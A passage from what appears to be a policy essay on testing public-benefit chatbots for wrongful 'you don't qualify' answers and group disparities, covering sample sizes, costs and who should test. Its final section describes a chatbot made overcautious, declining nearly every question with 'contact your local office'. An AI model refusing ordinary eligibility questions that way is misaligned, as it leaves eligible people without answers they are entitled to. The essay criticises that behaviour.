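All 1,500 questions must have "yes" as the correct answer, because only such questions can produce a false "no". They must also be independent. Asking one question 1,500 times, or changing only the name in it, tests how the chatbot handles that question, not SNAP in general. The whole caseworker benchmark has about half that many questions, and many of them do not ask whether someone qualifies.

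Matched questions can reduce the number a great deal. Only the questions with different outcomes for the two groups show a gap. Suppose that 2.5% of questions produce a false "no" for both groups, another 2.5% only for the second group and 0.5% only for the first. The error rates are still 3% and 5%, but the test now needs about:

7.84 × (0.025 + 0.005 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 580 questions

The test needs fewer questions because errors that both groups share no longer add noise to the comparison. If the two groups' errors were unrelated, the test would again need about 1,500 questions, although it could use the same ones for both groups. Random variation in a model's replies makes the two groups' errors look less alike than they are, which is another reason to ask each question several times.

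A real test would compare more than one pair of groups. With 12 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Testers can keep the overall risk at 5% by limiting the risk in each comparison to one-twelfth of that, which raises the number of matched questions needed in this example from 580 to about 1,000.

A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the groups get equal answers. A test with 80% power to detect a two-point gap will miss a real gap of that size one time in five. Agencies should therefore publish the estimated gap with its margin of error. If both groups had the same error rate on 580 matched questions, but 3% of the questions were answered correctly for only one group, the margin would be about 1.4 percentage points either way. That would rule out a two-point gap but not a one-point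 gap.

### Who should do the testing

The organisation that offers a chatbot to users should have the main responsibility, because only it can test what they see. A test of the underlying model could not have shown whether New York City's chatbot, which searched the city's web pages, would state the city's rules correctly. English law already takes this approach to equality, since the court in *Bridges* held that a public body cannot leave its equality duty to a supplier.

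Many agencies would struggle to test their chatbots well, because few employees look after these tools and a county office is unlikely to have a statistician. The organisation that runs a chatbot also has an incentive to choose easy test questions.

Developers have the statisticians, and one correction to a model can help everyone who uses it. When someone asks ChatGPT directly about food assistance, only OpenAI can change the answer. Developers may reasonably object that they cannot track every benefit rule in 50 states, but they could start with the largest programmes, just as OpenAI tests health answers without covering every disease.

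A public body should own the test questions and answers. The US Department of Agriculture already oversees audits of SNAP cases in every state. It could maintain a shared set of questions, keep part of it secret and run surprise checks, much as Canada's Auditor General did with test calls to the tax agency. State agencies would then only have to run the test and fix any errors. The department is also responsible for the programme's budget, so it is not entirely neutral. It should therefore publish old questions and answers for others to check.

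### Objections to required testing

Cost is a serious objection to testing for a small agency but a weak one for a large programme. If two experts each spend 15 minutes on each of 1,000 questions, at $60 an hour, their work costs $30,000. Covering the 12 comparisons takes 24 versions of each question, and collecting five replies to each version produces 120,000 replies. At an assumed five cents each, including automatic grading, these cost $6,000. The total of $36,000 is about 7% of what New York City reportedly spent on its chatbot.

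In the earlier example with 10,000 eligible askers, lowering the rate of false "no"s from 5% to 4% would save them $86,400 a year. At an office with 500 eligible askers, it would save them only $4,320, so a separate test for that office would not be worth the money. This is the best argument for a shared set of test questions.

The test can be repeated when a model changes without redoing the answer key, which is the expensive part. This weakens another objection developers can raise, that models change so often that any result is soon out of date. In this example, a repeat costs $6,000, plus the cost of updating the answer key for any rules that have changed. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time, so an agency can test the new version before switching. The agency's contract should also require notice of updates, since Colorado's rule will apply only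 to covered systems.

A harder problem is that opponents can use test results against the tester, especially one that found a gap and did not correct it. US credit law partly solves this. A lender that voluntarily tests whether it treats applicants equally can generally keep the results out of a discrimination case if it corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection does not cover tests the law requires, so lawmakers cannot simply copy it into a testing mandate.

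Requiring public agencies to test their chatbots and publish the results is better than secrecy, because agencies would no longer benefit from not testing and people would know which answers to distrust. Private companies could get a limited period to correct a fault before regulators may penalise them for it. Users should keep their own claims under both arrangements. If a test shows that a chatbot wrongly told people for six months that they didn't qualify for a benefit, those who relied on its answers need to know so that they can apply.

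Testing could also make chatbots too cautious. A developer worried about blame for false "no"s can eliminate them by having the chatbot answer every question with "contact your local office". The models in the British benchmark almost never declined to answer, so this is not yet a common fault, but penalizing only wrong answers would encourage it.

Such caution could leave just as many eligible people believing that they do not qualify. In the earlier illustration, the original chatbot gives 500 of 10,000 eligible people a false "no". Suppose that a more cautious version gives only 100 but declines to answer another 4,000 people. If those 4,000 rely on friends and guesswork, and 10% of them wrongly conclude that they do not qualify, that adds 400 people and brings the total back to 500, even though the test would show an 80% fall in false "no"s. A fair test therefore has to count unanswered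 questions as failures too, unless the chatbot asks for a fact it needs or directs the person to help they can reach.
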